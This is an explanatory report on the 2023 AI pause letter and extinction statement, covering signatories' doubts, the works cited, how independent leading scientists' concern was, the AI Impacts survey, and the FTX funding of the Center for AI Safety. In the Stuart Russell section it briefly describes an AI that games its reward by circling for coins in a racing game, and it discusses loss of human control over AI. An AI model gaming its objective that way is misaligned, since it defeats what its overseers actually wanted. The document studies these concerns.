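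Early reports of the total are hard to reconcile because of the pause in displaying names. Fortune reported about 1,100 signatures on 29 March and Reuters reported 1,800 two days later, but Vice reported more than 30,000 that same week. The larger figure probably included names the institute had received but not yet checked. The same may be true of the 50,000 that Struckman and Kupiec give for the first two months, since the institute's own count in early May was little more than half that. By 21 September the institute was claiming more than 30,000 signatures (Future of Life Institute, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*, 2023).

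### Signing without agreeing

Some signatories qualified or withdrew their support almost at once. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, told WIRED it was time to "take a pause for the good of everyone", but he also wrote on Twitter that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, said he disagreed with parts of the letter and was not personally worried about existential dangers. Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University asked the institute to remove his name a day after he signed.

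Struckman and Kupiec found that such reservations were common. They emailed 143 people, mostly the earliest signatories with public addresses and others connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Hardly anyone had signed expecting a pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one person who asked not to be named had not read the whole text.

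They signed anyway because they thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to take notice. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so "you weigh it up."

About three-quarters of the people the students contacted did not contribute, and those with something to explain may have been more likely to answer, so the sample can't show what share of all signatories had doubts. But the interviewees approved the way the paper presents them, and they were among the experts whose names had made the letter newsworthy. The institute responded to reports of such doubts by saying that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent" and that this was fine, which is a reasonable attitude for an organizer. An official trying to learn what experts believe can treat a signature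 on the pause letter as good evidence of unease about the pace of AI, but not of support for a moratorium.

### The researchers whose work the institute cited

The institute cited 12 books and papers in a footnote to support its opening claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, comes first alphabetically. All four objected publicly, complaining of hype and longtermism in a joint statement. Bender also wrote on Twitter that the institute had misused their research. She said they had warned about language models already in use, and that the harms had "never been about 'too powerful AI'" but about concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the natural environment and to the supply of reliable information.

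The disagreement was about where the danger comes from. In the letter, the institute wrote of "powerful digital minds" that their makers cannot control. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, attributes the harm to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Someone who accepts that view will want rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor, and may see little use in limiting the size of the next model.

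Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, had a similar complaint. The institute had cited a paper in which she and a co-author argued that present-day AI could already affect how societies handle climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI does not have to reach human-level intelligence to make those risks worse.

Tegmark answered that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. This is normal in academic writing, and nobody needs permission to cite a published paper. But it doesn't answer Bender, who objected to the paper being used to support that very sentence. A 2021 paper about the language models of its day could hardly have shown what human-competitive systems would do. The institute would have had a better case for citing the paper three paragraphs later, where it called for a step back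 from the race to "ever-larger" models, which Bender and her colleagues had criticized.

In response to the charge that it ignored present harms, the institute called discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs "deeply concerning" and said it had supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against them.

The footnote also lists a book by Tegmark, the institute's own president, and one by Russell, who had advised on the text, as part of the "extensive research" behind the warning. Another of the 12 works is a paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. He stood by the letter and told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

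### Twenty-two words and no remedy

When Hendrycks's organization published the extinction statement two months later, it left out nearly everything people had objected to in the pause letter. Hendrycks did not publicly describe this as a lesson from the institute's experience, but his reasons fit that reading well. He told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, that the main message can get lost in a longer text and that "people might object to small details". He told the New York Times that the center left out policy because it did not want to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which "dilutes the message" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He hoped the statement would lead other people to think about policies.

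Hendrycks's account suggests that the organizers expected disagreement among the signatories and wrote the 22-word statement to avoid it. The Columbia Journalism Review wrote instead that the signatories had limited themselves to 22 words because of their disagreements, which makes the statement sound like a compromise they negotiated.

The Center for AI Safety first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. Roose reports that it then reached several of the major AI laboratories, where some employees signed. More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication. The center confirmed each signature by email or through personal contact, which is much easier with a few hundred invited experts than with thousands of strangers.

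It is less clear how the center recruited the company chiefs. Neither Roose nor the center's press release specifies who approached Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, or whether their employees signed first. The request came at a convenient time for the three men, and signing committed them to nothing new. They had all met President Biden and Vice President Harris that month to discuss regulation. Altman had since told a Senate subcommittee that the risks of advanced AI warranted government intervention. A week before the statement's release, he and two OpenAI colleagues had proposed an international safety organization modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

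Altman had faulted the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer remarked that the 22-word statement hardly had more nuance, though it did drop the pause. He thought the lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for AI executives, since the statement made their technology sound powerful and left their future options open. Meyer, a journalist, was inferring their motives, and the executives may simply have agreed with the statement. His inference would explain why Altman signed a text with almost no detail in May after asking for more in March.

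### Whether David Krueger proposed the one-sentence form

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that in 2023 he had "initiated a statement" on the risk of extinction, and he gave its wording. Some people have credited him with the idea of a one-sentence statement, but he did not say in his testimony that the one-sentence form was his idea. The notes to an episode of the podcast For Humanity mention "his role" in the statement without describing it.

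The Center for AI Safety's press release and its web page for the statement do not mention Krueger, and Hendrycks told reporters that the center itself had chosen to keep the statement short. Krueger may well have proposed the short form, but his testimony and the center's pages do not establish that he did. His testimony is also imprecise about that period, since he dated the release of ChatGPT to 2023 instead of 2022.

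Krueger's part in the statement matters to the disagreement between the first two views. If a university researcher had the idea and took it to the center, then the center was serving worried experts, much as the first view holds. But Krueger was hardly an outsider. By his own account he had been talking about extinction for more than a decade, and like Hendrycks he later worked with the British government.

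### What a demand costs and what vagueness costs

A hypothetical letter that makes ten separate claims, each accepted by 90 percent of experts, illustrates Hendrycks's worry. If the experts' doubts are unrelated and they sign only if they agree with the whole text, about 35 percent will sign (0.9^10). A letter with just one of those claims could get 90 percent.

Vardi and Rosman showed that real signatories are more forgiving than that, so a long letter loses fewer of them than the arithmetic implies. But when people sign a text they only partly believe, nobody can tell from the list which parts they believe. Organizers can avoid this problem with a one-sentence statement, provided it is clear.

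A demand puts off both people who think it asks too much and people who think it asks too little. No one from OpenAI signed the pause letter, according to Vice, although some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft did. The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that Yudkowsky was nevertheless glad others were signing. A demand does not necessarily reduce the total number of signatures. The institute's letters with stronger demands had drawn more signatures, and the pause letter has far more names than the center gathered. But the institute lost the support of the people who ran the leading laboratories, whom it was asking to stop.

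Schneier (2023), a security expert who signed the one-sentence extinction statement, explained what his signature meant in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, written two days after the statement appeared. He thought people should worry about catastrophic risk from AI and robotics, and he had in mind machines that act directly on the physical world. Other signatories may have had something quite different in mind. He ended by telling himself to "learn not to sign on to group statements".

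To build a wide coalition, the center gave up control over how officials would respond. An official who accepted the statement could respond with a research grant, a licensing system or a ban. The signatories with the most staff and the best access to officials were also free to propose a response, and OpenAI's executives had published theirs a week earlier. Altman already supported licenses for the makers of the most advanced models, a policy that other signatories might have considered too weak or useful mainly to OpenAI.

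Making a specific demand did not give the institute much control either. Governments did not adopt its moratorium and took steps closer to the milder measures on its list. But the demand made failure easy to see. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. Nobody can hold a government or a company to a "global priority" in the same way.

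Later organizers have tried to combine firmer demands with broader support. In 2025 the institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) named Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon among the signatories, so a short text with a firm demand can still attract people with varied politics. In July 2026 employees of leading AI laboratories issued a letter about preparing to slow AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* attributes its wide support partly to careful limits on the request. The employees made a smaller but still concrete request, for groundwork so that somebody could intervene later. They avoided words such as "pause" and did not spell out the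 full threat.

### What was ordinary and what was not

Most of what the organizers did in 2023 is common in petitions on other subjects. Petitioners usually sign a finished text. Organizers also often leave out a remedy to keep a coalition together, and the center told reporters openly that it had done so. Impostors are a common problem with online forms.

A few facts give the charge of orchestration more support. The institute drafted its letter with the heads of other AI nonprofits, so the groups were coordinating their message and not just reacting separately to GPT-4. It disclosed this within days but did not name the nonprofits, so readers could not check whether any of them received its grants. Bengio and Russell, who headed the list of signatories, had advised on the text, so newspaper readers who took them for independent experts endorsing someone else's letter were partly mistaken.

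The clearest case is Jaan Tallinn, who was a co-founder and board member of the institute. WIRED introduced him among the signatories only as a co-founder of Skype. The institute described him the same way in its press release that September, which listed him with Bengio, Steve Wozniak and others as one of the letter's "most prominent signatories". Tallinn said in the release that he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known, and added, "We wanted to see how people responded." The institute did not mention there that he helped to run it.

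## Whether leading scientists reached their concern independently

Bengio and Russell had advised on the pause letter before they became its first listed signatories, so their signatures are not evidence that the worry existed outside the campaign. Evidence that scientists reached their concern independently would have to come from those who would have been worried without the campaign.

Scientists are financially independent of the campaign if its donors did not pay for their work, and their beliefs are independent if they would have reached them without hearing the campaign's arguments or associating with its members. A professor who never received money from Open Philanthropy may have drawn all her concerns from Bostrom's book, while a grantee may have become afraid because of his own experiments years before he applied. It is reasonable to be persuaded by a good argument, but if ten scientists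 all rely on the same one, a mistake in it would mislead all ten.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton accepted part of the argument long before 2023. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), describes the two men talking at a Royal Society meeting in London. Asked afterward whether people could control an AI, Hinton said there was no good record of "less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". But he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and seemed more worried that governments would use it to terrorize people. Conn (2015) reports in *From The New Yorker* that Bostrom was then on the Future of Life Institute's science advisory board, so Hinton had at least met someone from the network.

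In 2023, Hinton mainly changed his estimate of when AI would become more intelligent than people. He said in an interview carried by Connecticut Public (2023) that he had long thought this was 30 to 50 years away, but now thought it might be only five. He was also unsettled when a chatbot he tested at Google appeared to understand a joke, an experience that an advocacy group is very unlikely to have arranged. *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) identifies the chatbot as Google's language model PaLM and reports that Hinton had more or less ignored the existential threat until then.

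He had also spoken up before the pause letter leaked. In an interview that CBS published three days earlier, on 25 March 2023, he was asked about the chance of AI wiping out humanity and replied that it was "not inconceivable" (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*). The institute had been approaching researchers for weeks by then, so he may have known that a letter was coming.

Hinton announced his departure from Google at the start of May. DW quotes him as saying he left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which he thought had behaved very responsibly. MIT Sloan reports that his age was another reason he left.

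Hinton gave two reasons for not signing the pause letter. First, he told CNN that "if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't", and that it would be hard to verify whether anyone had stopped (BigDATAwire (2023)). Fortune (2023) reported that he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" while counting himself among those who see an existential risk. Second, he had not wanted to criticize Google or other companies publicly before he resigned, according to the New York Times, quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*. Neither reason applied to the extinction statement, which he signed at the end of May, because it didn't mention a pause and he had left Google.

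Hinton is the best example of a leading scientist who reached his concern independently. His main financial tie was to an AI company, which gave him a reason to keep quiet. He had heard the argument from others, so his belief was not wholly independent, but he traced his alarm to an AI system he had used himself, and he rejected the institute's remedy.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio gives the most detailed account of a change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He began his research career in 1986 and for most of it gave no thought to misuse, because his results seemed far from human abilities. He later read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which Russell warns that people could lose control of superhuman machines. Bengio understood the argument but thought the danger would matter only in a distant future, and kept "looking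 the other way".

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to give neural networks. OpenAI had probably achieved this without any fundamentally new design, and he was working on a method that might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate for reaching human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He signed the pause letter, began to read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

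Bengio also credits a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May. Hinton argued that computers can share what they learn far faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits per second, so a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would soon surpass it.

Bengio's account doesn't mention his funding. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes a grant of $2.4 million over four years for technical research on the risks of advanced AI. Bengio and his co-investigators received $1.6 million, and two professors at McGill University received the rest. Open Philanthropy also recommended $2 million over two years for safety research at the same institute, now called Mila, but it is unclear whether this came before or after he changed his mind.

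Some people who discussed the 2017 grant online thought Bengio had already been persuaded to take AI risk seriously. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter remembers him as "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" three years earlier and credits the institute's conference that year with changing his mind. Another credits David Krueger, then Bengio's student, who ran safety meetings at Mila. These are secondhand recollections, but they fit Gebru's claim that Tegmark changed Bengio's mind. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio says he had been interested in the subject for about a decade.

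Both versions can be true, because Bengio may have decided by 2017 that safety research was respectable and worth leading but become afraid only in 2023. If so, the grant came more than five years before his alarm and did not buy it. The grant may have contributed more slowly, by paying for people around him who knew the arguments when he found reason in ChatGPT to take them seriously. He was not financially independent of the campaign's donors, and his belief was only partly independent of its arguments.

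### Stuart Russell

Russell was worried earlier than either of them. In a 2014 essay he argued that with an advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Struckman and Kupiec describe a harmless example in which an AI told to maximize its score in a racing game drives in circles collecting coins instead of advancing along the course. A much more capable system with a badly chosen goal might do real damage in the same way.

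Concern about badly specified goals is older than any of the organizations. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning (training by reward), told Struckman and Kupiec that his textbook cites Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, on the problem. A computer scientist could therefore have learned of the concern without any contact with effective altruists.

Russell's financial ties are the closest of the three. He led one of the projects funded by Musk's 2015 gift to the institute, and Open Philanthropy was the main backer of CHAI when he founded it at Berkeley in 2016. This funding came after his essay, so it cannot explain why he wrote it, but it did help him develop and spread the argument. Bengio learned the argument partly from Russell's book, so the first two people listed on the pause letter did not reach their concern independently.

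### Yann LeCun and other dissenters

LeCun had worked in the same field as Hinton and Bengio for decades and had seen the same systems appear, but he signed neither 2023 statement. He argued that language models did not understand the physical world and could not plan, that human-level AI was not close, and that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone. Bengio had held similar views. He says he once dismissed the danger because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, society would benefit greatly from AI long before then, and nobody could design safety measures for systems that did not yet exist. He thought these reasons were still common among his colleagues.

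Three such well-informed people disagreed, which suggests that the evidence available in 2023 did not compel either conclusion. Bengio thinks psychology plays a part, because researchers find it painful to accept that their life's work may be destructive. He adds that people on both sides, himself included, may be biased. The same test of financial independence should apply to LeCun. Meta employed him, and a salary from an AI company is at least as strong a financial interest as a research grant. Neither LeCun's salary nor Bengio's money from Open Philanthropy refutes their arguments.

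The dissenters' views are no more uniform than the signatories'. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that researchers in AI ethics generally consider uncontrollable AI very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future, and that many disputes about funding and good faith follow from this. But those researchers also hold companies like Meta responsible for present harms, and LeCun, who also dismisses the danger, did not share that complaint. By the standard used for the worried scientists, two people who dismiss the danger for unrelated reasons are stronger evidence than two who repeat the same reason.

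### What signatories of the pause letter feared

The interviews by Struckman and Kupiec also show what less famous signatories feared. The contributors lived on five continents and included retired academics, law professors and chief executives. The two students had made a point of writing to signatories connected with MIT, where Tegmark teaches, so their method probably favored people close to the Future of Life Institute. Even so, most contributors did not share the institute's worst fear.

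Many were worried about things other than extinction. Barto worried about propagandists, Moshe Vardi about better phishing emails, and Phillip Isola of MIT about weapons. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought a few companies were becoming more powerful than most countries. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, objected to releasing products that nobody understood, which he called "just bad engineering". A few did fear extinction. The programmer James Koppel argued that even a 1 percent chance of it was enough reason not to build more powerful systems.

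Reiner thought the letter would give cautious companies "some cover", while Winfield wanted to reach regulators and expected little from the signatures themselves.

These signatories had plainly not adopted the institute's views, so their beliefs were independent of it. For the same reason, most of their signatures don't support the claim that AI might cause extinction. The institute seems to have chosen a long list over one limited to people who shared its main fear.

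### A survey of 2,778 researchers

A survey can include people who would never sign a letter. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran the largest one from 2023 for the research group AI Impacts and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could find who had published in six leading AI venues in 2022. They reached 18,459 working addresses, offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent.

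Each respondent saw at most one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

| What causes the outcome, as the question put it | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
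| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the total divided by the number of people. They differ because most respondents gave low figures and a minority gave very high ones. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 45 and 70 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is 16.2 percent, as in the first row. If the most pessimistic researcher had said 20 percent instead of 70, the mean would have been 11.2 percent and the median would still be 5 percent. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, while the mean also reflects how high the most worried researchers' estimates are. Both figures are accurate, so an advocate can honestly quote the mean and a skeptic the median.

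The second row covers losing control of AI, which is only one way AI advances could cause the disaster. It cannot be more likely than all the ways together, yet its median is twice as high. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not known to be good forecasters, and cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Leading researchers have also misjudged their own field. According to the New Yorker profile, Tomaso Poggio of MIT said in October 2014 that a machine able to describe pictures was at least twenty years away, but Google announced one a month later.

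Nonresponse is another weakness. If a quarter of all researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more, but were twice as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey, they would make up 40 percent of respondents. In the actual survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the risk that high, depending on the question. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague to avoid attracting worried people in particular, and found no sign of a large bias when they checked.

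AI Impacts had asked the first two questions in 2022, before ChatGPT and both statements, and the medians were also 5 and 10 percent. The 2022 samples were small, at about 150 people each, but they suggest that the campaign neither created the concern nor spread it much among researchers. The date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task did move up, from 2060 to 2047. That kind of change had alarmed Hinton and Bengio, but the typical respondent did not become more pessimistic.

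The respondents gave little support to the institute's remedy. About 35 percent said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 percent chose faster progress and 27 percent chose the current pace. About 70 percent wanted society to give safety research more priority.

Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety work, paid for the survey, which is the best check on how widely researchers shared its concern. Grace and colleagues thank Tegmark, Tallinn and Hendrycks, among many others, for their help. A funder can influence a survey through the choice of questions, without altering the answers. One set of questions began with a summary of Russell's 2014 argument and then asked whether it pointed to an important problem. A majority of respondents, who had just read only one side, called the problem very important or one of the most important in the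 field.

There are still good reasons to trust the figures. The team registered its plan in advance, kept most of the questions from earlier surveys and published results that were inconvenient for the campaign, such as those on the pace of AI progress. However, a repeat survey funded by someone with no stake in AI safety would be useful.

### Later surveys and the effect of familiarity

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of the experts surveyed were skilled in machine learning but knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned. Similarly, in the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had thought a great deal about the question gave a median of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little about it.

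This result may arise because people who are already frightened are more likely to study the arguments, as Grace and colleagues point out. People in AI safety may instead take it to mean that anyone who studies the arguments will come to accept them. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to teach the arguments to randomly chosen researchers and see whether their estimates rose.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event, who were not a sample of experts, answered a version of the first AI Impacts question before the discussion began. Their median fell in the range from 40 to 60 percent. The paper attributes the gap between this and the AI Impacts result partly to differences in wording and more than two years of progress in AI, and partly to the kind of people who choose to attend such an event. Self-selection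 also applies to lists of signatories, since the people on them chose to sign.

### Why one scientist may persuade more than a letter

Struckman and Kupiec observed that most people who signed the pause letter remained unknown to the public. Hinton, by contrast, was soon hearing from Musk and the White House, according to Fortune (2023). His fame explains much of this, but he had also given up a job to speak, whereas most people risk very little by signing a letter. Reporters could ask him what he meant, how sure he was and when he had changed his mind, and there was no organizer whose motives critics could question.

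Bristow and colleagues call people who help opposing groups understand each other "surprising validators." Hinton had helped invent the technology and praised the company he was leaving, so a skeptic could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of AI. Russell had been giving the same warning for nine years, so it was no longer surprising coming from him.

Agreement within a group can also be persuasive if its members have reasons to disagree. When employees of rival AI companies signed a joint statement in July 2026, Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the statement was striking because of the "many bitter rivalries" in the industry.

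Relying on one scientist is risky. In 2023, an official would have come away alarmed after listening only to Hinton but not after listening only to LeCun, though both had won the same prize for related work. Hinton disclaimed any expertise in what to do, telling the Guardian, "I'm not a policy guy." Reporters can also simplify a personal story until it is wrong. Bengio complained that the BBC had reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he had never said.

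The Center for AI Safety listed Hinton first among the signatories of its statement, less than a month after he announced his resignation from Google. Anyone who treated the resignation and the statement as separate evidence of concern was partly counting his opinion twice.

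## The FTX collapse and effective altruism's standing in 2023

The Center for AI Safety, which released the extinction statement in May 2023, had received at least $6.5 million in 2022 from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the most famous donor in effective altruism. When the statement appeared, he was awaiting trial for fraud.

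### From a student lunch to a bankrupt exchange

William MacAskill met Bankman-Fried in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT. According to Fortune (2022), MacAskill pitched him over lunch on "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. Bankman-Fried was easy to persuade, and MacAskill recalls in Swell AI's *Transcript for #361 — Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism* that he had already been active on a forum about utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most welfare. Bankman-Fried then worked for the trading firm Jane Street and, by his own account, gave away about half his salary.

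In 2017 Sam Bankman-Fried started a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Time describes the firm as "explicitly an EA project from the start". He co-founded FTX in 2019, and by early 2022 his estimated fortune was $24 billion.

FTX collapsed within days in November 2022. As *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* recounts, a news report raised doubts about the relationship between FTX and Alameda, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX had already spent, invested or given away much of it. A jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later.

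### What the Future Fund gave to AI safety

The FTX Future Fund had existed for less than nine months when FTX collapsed. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (February 2022), the fund's staff promised to give away at least $100 million that year and said they could spend up to $1 billion. By late June they had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, according to their update on the EA Forum. AI accounted for 76 of these, worth $20 million, which was less than the fund gave to effective altruism itself.

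The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to distribute as they thought best, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. These grants included $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model, and up to $490,000 for a summer course in machine learning safety. Like Open Philanthropy, the fund supported the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, setting aside up to $250,000 for a repeat.

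*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX and its executives had given or promised to over 70 AI organizations. That total overstates charitable giving, because $500 million of it bought shares in Anthropic. About $30 million was for AI safety grants.

The FTX Future Fund's five staff and advisers, including Nick Beckstead and Leopold Aschenbrenner, resigned on 10 November 2022. They wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that funded their grants, and that the fund would probably fail to honor many of the grants it had promised.

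Grantees who had already received FTX money risked having to return it. The managers of a bankrupt company can often reclaim its recent gifts, even from a charity that acted honestly, because the company gave away money it owed to others. The Alignment Research Center, a small AI safety group, decided not to wait for a demand. It wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that its $1.25 million grant "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors", and it later returned the grant, less its costs. It admitted that the choice was easy for a group that had spent little of the money and had other donors.

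BERI, another grantee, returned all its FTX funds. FTX sued two organizations close to the AI safety community, the Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone Infrastructure (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). Molly, who writes for Open Philanthropy's legal team, quotes a court examiner's finding that FTX recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without litigation. The FTX Foundation and related nonprofits said they had given away $190 million in all, according to Gamboa (2022).

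### The money paid to the Center for AI Safety

On 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, FTX's new managers asked a bankruptcy court in Delaware for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety's records. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) puts FTX's payments to the center at $6.5 million or more. According to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*, the payments ran from May to September 2022, and FTX's lawyers complained that the center had "rejected" their requests for a voluntary account of them. It is unclear how the matter ended. The center may be one of the nonprofits that settled, but the passage Molly quotes does not name them.

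The center's tax return suggests that almost all of its first-year income came from FTX. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety* gives its income for 2022 as $6.66 million. If that includes the $6.5 million from FTX, then FTX provided about 98 percent of the total. The remainder would be too small to include Open Philanthropy's first grant of $5.16 million, which Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, also drawing on tax filings, dates to 2023. This is an inference from totals, since none of these figures comes from a list of the center's donors for 2022.

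The center spent $817,000 in 2022 and ended the year with assets of $5.9 million, so it probably still had most of the FTX money when FTX failed. Its income rose to $16.1 million in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). By the time it published the extinction statement, it no longer needed Bankman-Fried's money, though repaying his gift might have taken much of its new income.

The Center for AI Safety also later hired Nick Beckstead, who had run Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Beckstead's *About Me* (2025) lists jobs as a program officer at Open Philanthropy, chief executive of the Future Fund and policy lead at the Center for AI Safety.

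The Future of Life Institute had no comparable dependence. The accounts it filed with the German parliament's lobby register show donations of just $21,898 in 2022, when Vitalik Buterin's earlier gift was still funding its work (Future of Life Institute).

### The Anthropic shares

Bankman-Fried bought about 8 percent of Anthropic in 2021 through an FTX subsidiary, according to Unchained. In March 2024, FTX's bankruptcy managers agreed to sell two-thirds of the stake to 24 buyers for $884 million (The Block, *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*). An Abu Dhabi investment company took more than half of these shares, and Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, spent $100 million. At that price, the full stake, which had cost $500 million, was worth about $1.3 billion.

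A month before the sale, FTX's managers announced that they expected to repay customers in full, which led some effective altruists to ask whether charities still needed to return their grants (Longterm Wiki). The rise in Anthropic's value helped the customers, but they had never agreed to let Bankman-Fried gamble with their deposits.

### What journalists inferred from his name

Bankman-Fried's trial took place in October 2023, while reporters were investigating who advised the American and British governments on AI. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) introduced effective altruism as "a movement made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried", although the sentence was about Open Philanthropy, which was spending Dustin Moskovitz's money. The same article covered the extinction statement and the center's grant from Open Philanthropy,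 so readers saw the warning discussed alongside Bankman-Fried during his trial.

Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* used Bankman-Fried's name to question whether the public could trust the taskforce, a government body. Taskforce member Paul Christiano sat on the board of Ought, and the article quoted a columnist who thought that anyone who took Bankman-Fried's money should feel compelled to return it. The article also mentioned Christiano's organization, the Alignment Research Center, but left out that the center had announced a year earlier that it would return the money.

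Nover reported the $6.5 million gift to the Center for AI Safety in *Hard Numbers* and called Bankman-Fried "a devotee of effective altruism". This is the most relevant of the three mentions because the money went to the organization behind the statement.

Politico's phrase is an example of taint by association. It may well have reflected how most readers had heard of effective altruism, but a fraudster's belief in a cause is not evidence against the cause. Hinton's worry about AI, for example, did not depend on where Bankman-Fried gave his money.

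The charge that the center depended on Bankman-Fried's money is more serious, and for 2022 it seems to be true. In principle, a group with one donor has a reason to say what that donor wants to hear. But by May 2023 Bankman-Fried had nothing left to give and the center had good reason to keep its distance from him, so his money can't explain the statement's wording. It does help explain why a new organization had the staff and savings to publish a statement, which supports the critics who say that donors decide which warnings the public hears.

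### Whether the movement's judgement was at fault

The inference from FTX's collapse that is hardest to dismiss is that effective altruists' judgement was unreliable. Organizations close to the movement were asking governments to trust their assessment of a danger that nobody had yet seen, and the movement had misjudged Sam Bankman-Fried, whom many of its members knew personally. The careers website 80,000 Hours had published an admiring interview in which the host described him as someone who went into business mainly to give the money away. Tiku (2022) made her accusation against the movement in her headline, *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny*.

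Some effective altruists had been suspicious of Bankman-Fried for years. Several people who had left Alameda in 2018 described their experience in comments under the resignation statement by Beckstead and colleagues. One remembered telling at least a handful of people at the time that Bankman-Fried "belonged in a jail cell", but thought they had taken it for hyperbole. Someone from Lightcone wrote that almost everyone he consulted had told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied more than most people, though none of them expected a huge fraud. Lightcone took Bankman-Fried's money anyway, partly because it reasoned that this would leave better donors with more to spend elsewhere. Another commenter had asked leaders of the movement about him in 2021 and heard only that the split at Alameda had been hard.

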